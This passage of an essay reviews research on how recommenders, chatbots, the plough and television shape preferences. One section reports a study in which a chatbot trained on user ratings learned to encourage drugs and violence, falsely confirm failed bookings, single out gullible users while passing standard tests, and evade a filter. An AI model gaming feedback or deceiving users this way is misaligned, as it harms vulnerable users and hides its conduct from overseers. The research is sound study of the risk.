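To avoid such influence, a company would need to know how a new recommender would change its users' preferences and how those preferences would have changed anyway. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to estimate both. They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$, a list of numbers, and each item as a vector $x$ of the same length. The item's value to the user is $u_t^{T}x$, the sum of the products of matching entries. If a user's preferences for documentaries and comedies are (0.9, 0.1), a documentary, (1, 0), is worth 0.9 to her and a comic documentary, (0.5, 0.5), is worth 0.5.

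The company can't observe $u_t$, only what it showed her and what she picked. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on such records to estimate each user's next preferences. They assumed that people usually pick what they value most, with some randomness, and trained the network to find preferences that would explain the recorded choices under that assumption. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they had it produce a list of items, simulated the user's pick, added the pick to her history, and repeated these steps.

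They then compared the forecast with a shift they considered safe:

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{T}u_t^{\pi}-x_t^{T}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item she picks under the recommender $\pi$, $u_t^{\pi}$ represents the preferences she has developed under it, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ represents those she would have after a safe shift. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over chance. Suppose she watches a documentary on each of ten evenings, with preferences of (0.9, 0.1), and that her preferences after a safe shift would be (0.5, 0.5). Each documentary is worth 0.9 to her instead of 0.5, so $D$ is 10 × 0.4 = 4. $D$ is large when people enjoy what they watch only because the system has changed their preferences.

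One candidate for $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the user's initial preferences, but people's tastes also change without a recommender. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare the user with someone who could survey all the content and choose freely. Since nobody can do this, they use a random recommender as a substitute and call the changes that occur under it natural preference shifts.

They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Each user's preferences were represented as a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. Following an economic theory of "chosen preferences", users shifted towards tastes that the items they expected to see would satisfy, while giving some weight to their current tastes.

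The table gives the total value of the items users picked, judged by three sets of preferences. The last column, $D$ relative to natural shifts, is the first figure minus the third.

| Recommender | Judged by users' preferences at the time | Judged by their initial preferences | Judged by natural shifts | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Optimises over a long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
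| Long horizon, with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The long-horizon recommender scored highest on the standard measure of engagement, but the content its users watched had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. The penalty removed most of this effect and reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

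Those figures come from training on the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained the recommenders on the neural network's imitation of those users, the penalty still worked. The network overestimated the sum of the three measures for the recommender without a penalty, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. But it correctly ranked the penalised recommender higher, which is what a company choosing between them would need to know.

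Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that a long-horizon system would gain from shifting preferences, and that not every real setting works this way. Their baseline, a random recommender, is also debatable, because a random recommender also moved users' interests in Jiang and colleagues' simulations. If the woman had no streaming service, she might read or go out.

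### Meta-preferences and limits on influence

A more basic objection is that whether a shift is natural has little to do with whether the person wants it. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recipe service that gave him a taste for mushrooms would help him, but Carroll and colleagues' method could penalise it. If random recipes gave him a craving for doughnuts that he regretted, the method would treat the craving as safe.

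Carroll and colleagues can reply that they meant only to flag unusual shifts for someone to investigate. This is a fair defence of using the measure for monitoring, but a weaker defence of using it to train recommenders, because a recommender penalised for unusual shifts will avoid welcome changes along with unwelcome ones. As they point out, their 2024 model has a related gap. Its reward functions score actions and their results, so a person can't directly say which changes in her own preferences she would welcome.

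Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn people before showing them something likely to change their preferences, much as film ratings warn about content. It could also tell a user what it has inferred, for example that she likes 1970s musicals, and let her say whether that is right. They concede that a system could bypass these safeguards by changing people's meta-preferences first, and that nobody knows how easy this would be.

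Kanwal and Tran treat meta-preferences as limits on what a system may do while it tries to benefit someone. One of these limits, bounded influence, restricts how far the system may move her preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \sum_t \Delta_t\le B,\qquad \Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for all } t$$

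In Kanwal and Tran's notation, $\theta_t$ stands for preferences alone, and $d$ measures distance. The gap at each time must stay below a cap, $\delta_{\max}$, and the sum of the gaps must not exceed a budget, $B$. The baseline can be something other than the absence of a system. For educational software, they suggest a comparison with a human tutor.

Suppose the woman's liking for documentaries would stay at 0.4 without the service, but with it rises to 0.5 after one month and 0.6 in each of the next three. The gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7. This is acceptable if the budget is 1 and the cap on each gap is 0.25. After two more months at 0.6, however, the total is 1.1, which exceeds the budget even though her taste has not changed since the second month. The budget therefore penalises a lasting change more than a passing one, even if she is glad of it.

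Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far they are from the baseline. The cap would allow a jump of 0.24 in a single day. It would also allow a system that is equally likely to push her strongly towards documentaries or strongly away from them, because the formula compares averages. A designer could fix both faults by limiting the change at each step and measuring the distance separately for each possible outcome.

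Some of Kanwal and Tran's other limits address the cases that Carroll and colleagues describe. "Reflective endorsement" requires that the person not regret the outcome when she looks back. It has the same flaw as final reward, because Bob the conspiracy theorist has no regrets. "Epistemic integrity" would protect Bob, because it requires that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs on which a person's preferences depend. Kanwal and Tran leave the budget, the cap, the distance measure and the baseline for others to choose. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

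### Assistants that learn from their users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated what might happen if a company trained a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with a small language model that already had safety training and used other language models to play the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the chatbot to give more answers like those the simulated users had rated highly.

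The chatbot learned harmful behaviour in all four settings within a few rounds of training. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and agreed with users' political views, however extreme. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told users the booking had gone through. It said less about the drawbacks to users who were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and many more of them went ahead.

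Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users by signs such as gullibility or dependence on it, and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model. Safety examples had little effect even when they made up three quarters of the training data. In the booking setting, using a second model to filter out bad conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

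These results show what a chatbot learns to do, but give little evidence of what its users come to want. Users' decisions changed only in the setting with smoking and similar choices, where the chatbot influenced them mainly by leaving out facts, which affects beliefs. Williams and colleagues also assumed that users who went ahead with these choices would enjoy them and then give higher ratings, which they admit is unrealistic. Training covered only one or two exchanges per conversation. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction about long horizons. The researchers' best defence is that the danger requires only a few real users who reward bad answers, and such users surely exist.

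A later simulation has assistants holding people's values in place. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant that keeps an estimate $M$ of the user's values $V$. There is also a set of values $E$ that would suit the user's circumstances best, and it changes over time. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of other people, the rules are

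$$M_{t+1}=M_t+\lambda(V_t-M_t),\qquad V_{t+1}=V_t+\alpha(M_t-V_t)+w(E_t-V_t)$$

The assistant updates its estimate at rate $\lambda$. The user moves towards the assistant's estimate of her at rate $\alpha$, and towards what her circumstances call for at rate $w$. Because the estimate is always slightly out of date, the assistant pulls her towards her past self. If circumstances change at a steady speed $v$, her values end up trailing them by

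$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v$$

With the default settings ($\lambda=0.1$, $w=0.05$ and $v=0.002$), she trails by 0.04 if the assistant has no influence on her ($\alpha=0$), by 0.08 if $\alpha$ is 0.1, and by 0.24 if $\alpha$ is 0.5. An assistant that learns faster does less harm, and raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 while keeping $\alpha$ at 0.1 reduces the lag from 0.08 to 0.048.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, extreme change in circumstances. People under weak influence ($\alpha=0.1$) soon adapted, but those under strong influence ($\alpha=0.5$) remained poorly adapted to the new circumstances. They also kept using their assistants because of the model's assumption that people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are doing poorly.

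Tomašev and colleagues use a single parameter, $\alpha$, which they call "alignment strength", to represent both how closely the assistant follows its estimate of the user and how strongly it pulls her towards that estimate. They conclude that strong alignment causes lock-in, but the lock-in comes entirely from the pull. An assistant could in principle act on an accurate picture of someone's values without influencing them. The simulation is more convincing as a warning about assistants that remember a lot and revise their estimates slowly.

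### How long the influence lasts

The models rest on different assumptions about what happens when the influence stops. Under Jiang and colleagues' rule, only seeing an item can change a user's interest in it, so the woman's interest in documentaries would stay at its new level indefinitely if she cancelled the service. Bob returns to his original preferences after a single step without conspiracy theories. Tomašev and colleagues' users gradually adopt whatever values suit their circumstances, at a rate the researchers chose. None of these researchers measured how quickly real preferences fade, so their simulations can't show whether a change would last after someone stops using the system.

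Data from real users could replace some of the assumptions. Carroll and colleagues' network needs only records of what people saw and chose, and correct predictions of how people would behave under a new recommender would be a reason to trust it. But it would still have to infer preferences from choices, so it could predict the woman's viewing perfectly and still wrongly classify a change in her beliefs as a change in her preferences.

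## Natural experiments with the plough, television and other earlier technologies

Nobody has used an AI assistant for thirty years, so researchers who simulate its long-run influence have to assume how quickly preferences change and whether they change back. Economists can assume less about older technologies because they can compare places that got the plough or television early with places that got it late or never. These comparisons are natural experiments, in which an accident of history or geography takes the place of random assignment.

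### When uneven spread can replace a lottery

Suppose cable television reaches one village in 2002 but has not reached another by 2003. Researchers can compare how much women's survey answers change in each village, just as Rahman and colleagues compared changes among people who talked to a chatbot with changes among people who read a text. But Rahman and colleagues assigned people at random, whereas a cable company chose which village to connect.

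The comparison is fair only if, without cable, the first village would have changed as much as the second. It wouldn't be fair if the cable company started with villages that were already modernising, or if a paved road reached the first village in the same year as cable. Researchers can check whether the villages were changing at the same rate before cable came, but they can't observe what would have happened without it. The number of villages studied matters more than the number of people interviewed, because a thousand interviews in a single village couldn't separate the effect of cable from that of anything else that happened there in 2002.

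There may be no record of what people thought before a very old technology arrived. Researchers then look for an instrument, something that made people more likely to adopt the technology but had no other influence on the outcome. For farming tools, they have used the kinds of crops that would grow on people's land.

### The plough

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that people's views about whether women should work outside the home come from how their ancestors farmed. Women can use a hoe or digging stick while looking after children. A plough requires upper-body strength, to pull it or control the animal pulling it, and it is dangerous near a toddler. Ploughed land also needs less weeding, which was usually a job for women and children. Men therefore took over the farm work where people used ploughs, and in Boserup's view these societies came to believe that a woman's natural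 place was in the home.

Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested this with anthropological records of 1,265 ethnic groups before industrialisation. They matched 7,612 present-day languages to these groups to estimate how much of each country's population descends from plough users. In countries where everyone has plough-using ancestors, the share of women who are in the workforce is 12.4 percentage points lower than in countries where nobody does, after adjusting for income, climate and several features of the ancestral societies. The average across countries is 51%. The share of firms with a female owner is 15 points lower, and the share of parliamentary seats held by women is 5 points lower. Plough ancestry accounts for about 6% of the variation between countries in women's employment.

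The table shows how the results change as the people in the comparison share more of their surroundings. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, between full plough ancestry and none.

| Comparison | Women in the workforce | People who agree that men have more right to scarce jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Between countries | −12.4 | +19.3 |
| Between districts of the same country | −0.2 | +10.0 |
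| Between ethnic groups in the same district | −4.0 | not measured |
| Between children of immigrants in the United States (work) or Europe (attitudes) | −4.3 to −6.2 | +7.0 to +9.4 |

The −0.2 is indistinguishable from zero. Alesina and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the survey recorded where people lived but not their ethnicity. In census data from eight countries, which did record ethnicity, the gap was 4 points. The figures in the lower rows are all smaller than the figures between countries, so national laws, markets or other conditions probably explain part of the gap between countries.

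Societies that already favoured men may have been quicker to take up the plough, so Alesina and colleagues used crops as instruments. Ploughing helps a lot with wheat, barley and rye, which need large areas prepared quickly, but much less with sorghum and millet. Groups whose land suited wheat, barley and rye were more likely to adopt the plough, and with these instruments the estimated effect on women's employment grew to 21.6 points.

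I find this less reassuring than it looks. Land that suited sorghum and millet hardly predicted whether a group used the plough, but it does predict that 19 points more women work today. Something other than the plough must therefore connect those crops with women's employment, and it could also connect wheat with women's employment. Alesina and colleagues tested statistically whether the two instruments agree, and the test fails for employment but not for firm ownership or parliamentary seats.

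The basic correlation has held up well. *The effect of plough agriculture on gender roles* (Baiardi and Naghi, 2024) used machine-learning methods that allow for more complicated relationships between the variables, and found an even larger effect on women's employment. *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality* (Vu, 2025) found that plough ancestry doesn't predict how many men work, which it might if the correlation merely reflected some general feature of labour markets. The correlation also held after adjusting for the tendency of neighbouring countries to resemble each other.

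### Values that outlast the tool

Most people in these surveys have probably never ploughed a field. If the plough affects them, either institutions preserved its influence or parents passed it on. *Persistence a critical review* (2023) treats how an influence lasted as a separate question from whether old differences persist and whether historical data can reveal their cause.

Immigrants help to separate the effect of values from that of institutions because they bring their values with them but leave their country's laws and employers behind. Alesina and colleagues looked at American-born daughters of immigrants, who all face American laws and employers. Those with plough ancestry were 4.3 to 6.2 percentage points less likely to be in the workforce, depending on which parent's country defined their ancestry. This is 35–50% of the gap between countries, and the European data on attitudes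 give almost the same share. Alesina and colleagues cautiously suggest that this share of the effect comes from norms that families pass on.

There are reasons for caution. Emigrants aren't typical of the people they leave behind, and those who settle among compatriots may keep part of their old social environment. The European estimate falls by about half without an adjustment for income in the parents' country. When Vu added a measure of how unstable the ancestral climate had been, the estimates for immigrants' children became much less precise. A woman's employment also doesn't depend only on her own wishes. Among married women in the American data, those whose husbands had plough ancestry were 4.5 to 6.5 percentage points less likely to work.

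Even if families did pass something on, it may have been practical advice rather than something they valued for its own sake. Alesina and colleagues treat cultural beliefs as rules of thumb, which save people the effort of working out what is best each time. On this reading, a woman who learned from her grandmother that mothers should stay at home has inherited outdated advice about how to run a household. This is close to the transmission account. On the shaping account, her family came to value the arrangement in itself and would keep to it even if they knew it no longer served any other purpose, as Rigoli and Lennon's rats kept working for a cue after they no longer wanted the sugar water.

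The attitude questions don't clearly separate values from beliefs about men and women. Plough ancestry predicts agreement that men should have more right to jobs when jobs are scarce, which sounds like a value. It also predicts agreement that men make better political leaders, which is at least partly a belief about what men and women are like. Vu found that folklore in countries with more plough ancestry more often portrays men as violent and active and women as dependent and domestic. Such stories could shape children's expectations of men and women as easily as their preferences.

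If people inherited rules of thumb, they should rely on them less where tradition has been a poor guide. Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn reported in 2021 that people whose ancestors lived through unstable climates are less attached to tradition. Vu found that the plough's influence on migrants' children is weaker in such groups, which supports the idea that people inherit rules of thumb. However, this result came from a survey with wider coverage. In the original American and European data, the estimate was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. *Understanding cultural persistence and change* also found major inconsistencies between Giuliano and Nunn's description of their analysis and their code, and a more nuanced relationship between climate instability and tradition once the two matched.

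Choices that require people to give something up would be better evidence of what they want. In *Traditional Agricultural Practices and the Sex Ratio Today*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn argue that societies that used the plough came to value boys more than girls, and that this has led to male-biased sex ratios among their descendants through sex-selective abortion. Parents who end a pregnancy because the child would be a girl clearly prefer a son to a daughter. But they may want a son because they expect, perhaps correctly, that he will earn more or support them in old age, in which case having a son is a means to an end.

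Such values can change in every group even while the differences between groups last for centuries. In the United States, the share of women aged 35–44 in the workforce rose from 25% to 46% between 1950 and 1970. That 21-point rise is larger than the 12.4-point gap between full plough ancestry and none.

### Cable television in rural India

Researchers can observe the same people before and after television arrives. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster did this in *The Power of TV* (2009), using a survey of 2,700 households in 180 Indian villages that ran from 2001 to 2003. Cable arrived in 21 of the villages during the survey, while 91 had it throughout and 68 did not have it at all. In the year cable arrived, women in those villages became less tolerant of wife-beating, had more say in household decisions, became less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and had fewer pregnancies.

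Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of these results with the original data and code, but found that several depend on the choice of measure. Interviewers had asked whether a husband may beat his wife in each of six situations. After cable arrived, women approved in 0.16 fewer situations on average. Approval fell by 7 percentage points for bad cooking, 5 for a question about money and 4 for neglecting the children. It hardly changed for suspected infidelity or for leaving home without telling her husband, and the small fall for showing disrespect could be chance. The share of women who rejected beating in all six situations stayed the same. If women had come to object more strongly to violence itself, approval should have fallen more evenly. They may instead have changed their minds about which faults are serious.

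Another problem is that Jensen and Oster described the question about money as asking about a wife whose family fails to provide expected money or jewellery, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who misuses household money. Without this question, the average fall is 0.11 situations, which is only marginally distinguishable from chance.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones also point out that the results rest on the 21 villages where cable arrived during the survey. In their simulations, surveys of this design usually missed effects of a realistic size, and the effects they did find were more likely than usual to be false positives. They also doubt that the villages that got cable had been following the same trends as the others beforehand. In their reconstruction of the schooling data, enrolment was already unusually low in the year before cable came.

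The transmission account can explain most of what Jensen and Oster found. Women may have learned from programmes about city life that other wives don't accept beatings, or just which answers educated people approve of. The measure of household decisions includes whether a woman needs permission to visit the market or her relatives, which could change because her husband watched television too. The best evidence for shaping comes from the question about sons, because it is directly about an outcome. Women with some education became 14 percentage points less likely to want their next child to be a boy. But as with the sex ratios, they may only have learned that daughters can earn a living.

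Cable had almost no effect on tolerance of beating among women without schooling, who made up 54% of the sample. This fits poorly with the transmission account, because if television worked by supplying information, one might expect it to matter most to women with the fewest other sources. Lack of exposure explains only part of the result, since among unschooled women with no television at home, 38% watched every week in villages with cable, compared with 7% in villages without it. Unschooled women may have found the programmes hard to follow, or they may have learned the same things as other women but had less power to act on them.

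### Soap operas in Brazil

In Brazil the pattern was the reverse. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) found that women in areas that received the Globo network had significantly fewer children, and that the effect was strongest among women of lower socioeconomic status. Globo had an effective monopoly on the soap operas, or novelas, and reached different areas in different years. La Ferrara and colleagues (2008) noted in an earlier version of the study, which used census data from 1970 to 1991, that families in the novelas were much smaller than real ones.

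Births fell among women in the middle and later parts of their childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children sooner rather than starting later. La Ferrara and colleagues found no sign that the result came from Globo's choice of where to broadcast first. The names parents gave their children and the content of the novelas also suggested that the novelas themselves had an influence, and not just television.

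Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), a blog post about the study, presents it as a case where television seems to have altered social values. The study is good evidence that television altered behaviour, but a woman might stop at three children instead of five for any of these reasons:

- She learned that couples can limit the size of their families.
- She saw small families living comfortably and concluded that hers would too.
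- She stopped expecting her neighbours to disapprove.
- She came to want a smaller family for its own sake.

Only the last of these four possibilities is a change in her ends, but any of them could lead her to stop having children sooner. The first two fit the stronger effect on poorer women especially well, since those women probably had less access to other information. The names suggest a change in taste more strongly, because parents rarely choose a name as a means to something else. But parents may also have heard a name on television that they would have liked anyway, and in either case the names aren't evidence of how many children they wanted.

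A survey could have narrowed this down by teaching women inside and outside the network's range the same facts about contraception and the cost of raising children, then asking how many children they would ideally have. Following women who moved out of range would also help. They would still know anything they had learned from the novelas, so a quick return to larger families would suggest that the novelas had worked as a reminder or through the opinions of neighbours who watched them.

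### From broadcasting to personalised systems

These studies make it harder to argue that a medium affects only trivial choices. If Boserup was right, the plough also influenced values in the way Bowles proposed, by changing who did which work. AI systems that take over some jobs and create others could do the same.

The size of these effects is a poor guide to what a chatbot or a personalised feed will do. Iversen and Palmer-Jones cite a review of research on persuasion which concluded that even convincing estimates of television's effects don't generalise from one setting to another, and that researchers haven't shown that the effects last. A broadcaster also sends everyone the same programme, whereas an assistant can answer a woman's own questions about her marriage. That might influence her more than a soap opera would, or less, because she can steer the conversation towards what she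 already believes.

Television may have changed attitudes partly because viewing was shared. In the Indian villages, women's autonomy increased after cable arrived, even among women with no television at home, who may have watched at a neighbour's house or picked up new attitudes in conversation. Users of a personalised feed each see something different, so they have less to discuss with each other and less reason to think that everyone's standards are changing.

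Personalisation also makes such effects harder to detect. If a feed made half of a village more traditional and the other half less so by the same amount, the average would stay the same, and comparing it with the next village's would show no effect. Comparison groups are also harder to find when a new system becomes available almost everywhere at once. But a company can change one user's feed without changing her neighbour's, so researchers who work with the company, or who build their own feed, can randomly assign people to different feeds.

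## Experiments on recommender systems

Experiments on recommenders have measured what people watch, how they rate it and what they think about politics. None of these measures preference directly, but random assignment makes the results easier to interpret than those of the television studies.

### False predicted ratings

Many services show a prediction of how much a user will like an item, such as 4.5 stars. In 2003 Cosley and colleagues found that these predictions influence how people rate films they have already seen. Later experimenters falsified the predictions for items that participants watched or heard during the session. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues report in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* that changing the prediction by one star moved people's ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. This happened with films, television shows,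 songs and jokes. They call the effect "preference pollution" because companies train their systems on ratings, which they treat as a record of what users like.

The prediction may have changed people's taste, so that they enjoyed the show more. Or it may have worked as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgments towards it. In the classic demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people guess what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those first asked whether it was more or less than 65% guessed higher than those given a lower number. People may also have taken the prediction as evidence of the show's quality. If a system that uses a viewer's history predicts 4.5 stars for a show she found merely decent, she may suspect that she missed something.

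Vague memories can't fully explain the effect, since it also appears when people rate a joke they have just heard. Carelessness can't fully explain it either, since it also appears when people are spending money. In one set of experiments, participants could buy songs at a price they named themselves, between 0 and 99 cents. A predicted rating one star higher raised that price by almost 20%, even when participants had to sample the songs first.

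Two other results point towards anchoring. Adomavicius and colleagues compared seven ways of displaying predicted ratings. None removed the effect, but when people answered with a number, graphical displays produced a smaller effect than numerical ones. If the prediction had changed how much people enjoyed the show, or had given them information about its quality, a picture with the same meaning should have worked about as well as a number. They also showed people lists of top recommendations without predicted ratings, and found no discernible effect on how people rated the items. Such a list still signals that the system expects the user to like the items, so if people were inferring quality from recommendations, the lists should have had some effect.

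Much of the 0.35-star difference is therefore probably a change in how people turn their enjoyment into a number. Researchers could test taste better without numbers by telling participants that the predictions were false, waiting a week and letting them choose which songs to hear again. Little research has examined whether the effect lasts even a day.

Preference pollution also seems unlikely to grow by itself. Suppose the woman would give most documentaries 3.5 stars, but the service predicts 4.5. She gives the next one 3.85. If the service uses that rating as its new prediction, she gives an equally good documentary about 3.62, and the one after that about 3.54. The error shrinks each time because a prediction that is one star too high raises her rating by only about a third of a star.

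### Why people watch what a system recommends

MovieLens is a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't show them. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, used it to separate the effect of noticing a film from the effect of learning that one would probably like it. For each of about 1,000 users, they ranked the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. They then randomly split each successive set of three films among three groups, one film per group, so that the groups had similar predicted ratings for that user.

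Users regularly answered a survey showing the titles and posters of ten films. For each film they hadn't seen, they said what rating they expected to give it and how sure they were. This made them think about the film without telling them what the system predicted. The table shows the results over about six months.

| Group of films | What the user saw | Share of films watched |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing from the experiment | 1.2% |
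| Exposure only | Title and poster in the survey | 1.4% |
| Recommended | The survey, and a place among the site's "top picks" with a predicted rating | 3.0% |

Exposure accounts for only 0.2 of the 1.8 percentage points that separate recommended films from the control group. This probably understates the effect of salience, because the top of the homepage is more prominent than a poster in a survey, and the same film could appear there on several visits. But the survey answers also support the view that recommendations influence users by informing them. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expected rating towards the system's prediction. Recommendations also made them more likely to open the film's page, by 4.5 percentage points from a baseline of 1.2%, whereas exposure in the survey did not. Users were more likely to watch films that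 they expected to like and felt sure about. A later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), reports that the effect of information was especially strong among less experienced users.

This seems to fit the transmission account. On average, the ratings people expected to give matched those they gave after watching, as would happen if they were learning about films and their tastes didn't change. However, MovieLens displays its predictions, which may also have pulled the later ratings towards them. Aridor and colleagues also assume that each film has a fixed quality for each user, which the user gradually discovers. Their experiment can show that information matters, but it wasn't designed to detect a change in taste.

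They also found that watching a film made people more certain about similar films. Learning alone could therefore cause part of the feedback loop in the simulations.

Netflix has run much larger experiments, but they measure viewing and not beliefs. To check the model of choice described earlier, Zielnicki and colleagues changed the homepages of eight groups of about a million users each for five weeks. Each group saw more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows or films in a certain language, in place of randomly chosen titles from outside it. The researchers then worked out where the lost viewing went:

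$$D_k=\frac{\text{change in the chance that a user plays title } k}{\text{total fall in the chance that she plays the titles shown less}}$$

If the less visible titles lose 100 plays and a baking show gains 15, for example, $D$ for the baking show is 0.15. Some of the lost plays go to no title, because people turn to something other than Netflix. The model's predictions of these shares correlated at 0.86 with the experimental results, which is a good reason to trust its estimates of how people move between titles. But the plays all took place while the homepages were different, so we can't use them to separate salience from taste.

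*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* reports an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. For 60 days, some kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the others received every improvement the engineers made. The improvements moved viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly to other titles in the top half of the popularity ranking. People with the improved system watched 1.2% more distinct titles and spent 0.37% more time watching.

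They also gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings in total, but a slightly smaller share of the titles they played got one. The researchers suggest that better recommendations led people to play some extra titles that they liked only moderately. Their theoretical model explains the results without any change in taste, by assuming that each user has a favourite title and that a better system is more likely to find it. That explanation is plausible for a two-month experiment, but the viewing figures would look much the same if people had developed new tastes for the less famous titles that the system kept showing them.

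### Taking personalisation away

If people get their tastes from a feed, they might lose some of those tastes when the feed stops catering to them. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested something close to this on an Indian video platform similar to TikTok. The platform replaced the personalised feed with random posts for 2 million randomly chosen users, while 6 million others kept the usual feed. Kalra focused on "toxic" posts, which verbally attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority.

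Over a month, people with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts on average and spent 35% less time on the platform. (Zielnicki and colleagues' model predicts that random recommendations would reduce viewing on Netflix by only 16%, perhaps because people can search for what they want.) The effects depended on what people had watched before. Among those who had seen the most toxic content, the random feed cut the number of toxic posts seen in the month by about half, from 38. Among those who had seen the least, it raised the number from 10 to 13.

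Sharing of toxic posts fell by 20%, less than viewing did, because users with the random feed were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. People with a strong interest in such posts drove this result. They also used the platform less and spent more time on other apps. Users who saw a few more toxic posts than usual did not share more of them. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, Kalra found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and could rule out a difference of 5 percentage points or more.

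Kalra concludes that what people do online depends mainly on tastes they already have. The experiment supports this for changes within a month. It is weaker evidence about where those tastes came from, because heavy viewers of toxic posts had used a personalised feed before the experiment, and a taste that the feed had strengthened over years might easily last through a month without it. They could also find similar posts on the other apps they turned to. Kalra estimates that seeing 1% fewer toxic posts reduces people's sharing of them by only 0.16%, but this figure comes from a model that assumes fixed preferences.

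Users with little previous interest in toxic content saw only three extra toxic posts in a month. Their behaviour shows that this small amount didn't quickly make them want more, but we can't infer from it what hundreds of such posts would do.

### Feelings and opinions on X

Experiments on the social network X provide the clearest evidence that a feed can change political attitudes. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and the extension treated a post as hostile if it contained at least four.

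For the first three days of the ten-day experiment, the extension did not change anyone's feed. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group, who saw 91% fewer of them than a comparison group. In a parallel experiment, it inserted about 11 extra hostile posts a day that matched the user's politics. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 points colder than theirs.

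These effects are small, and the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06. But Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each is as large as the change in American party feeling over about three years. Participants probably didn't just give the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

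Compared with an opinion about tax rates, warmth towards a party's supporters is closer to a preference, but it still depends on beliefs. For example, a Democrat who reads angry posts by other Democrats may come to believe that Republicans are more dangerous than he had thought.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own system. In 2023 users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which included posts from accounts they didn't follow, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two, chosen at random. Some therefore switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had. The table gives the effect of switching, in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and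 stayed on it.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, puts the effects on political opinions at 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. She calls these effects small by the usual conventions but points out that they took only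 seven weeks to appear.

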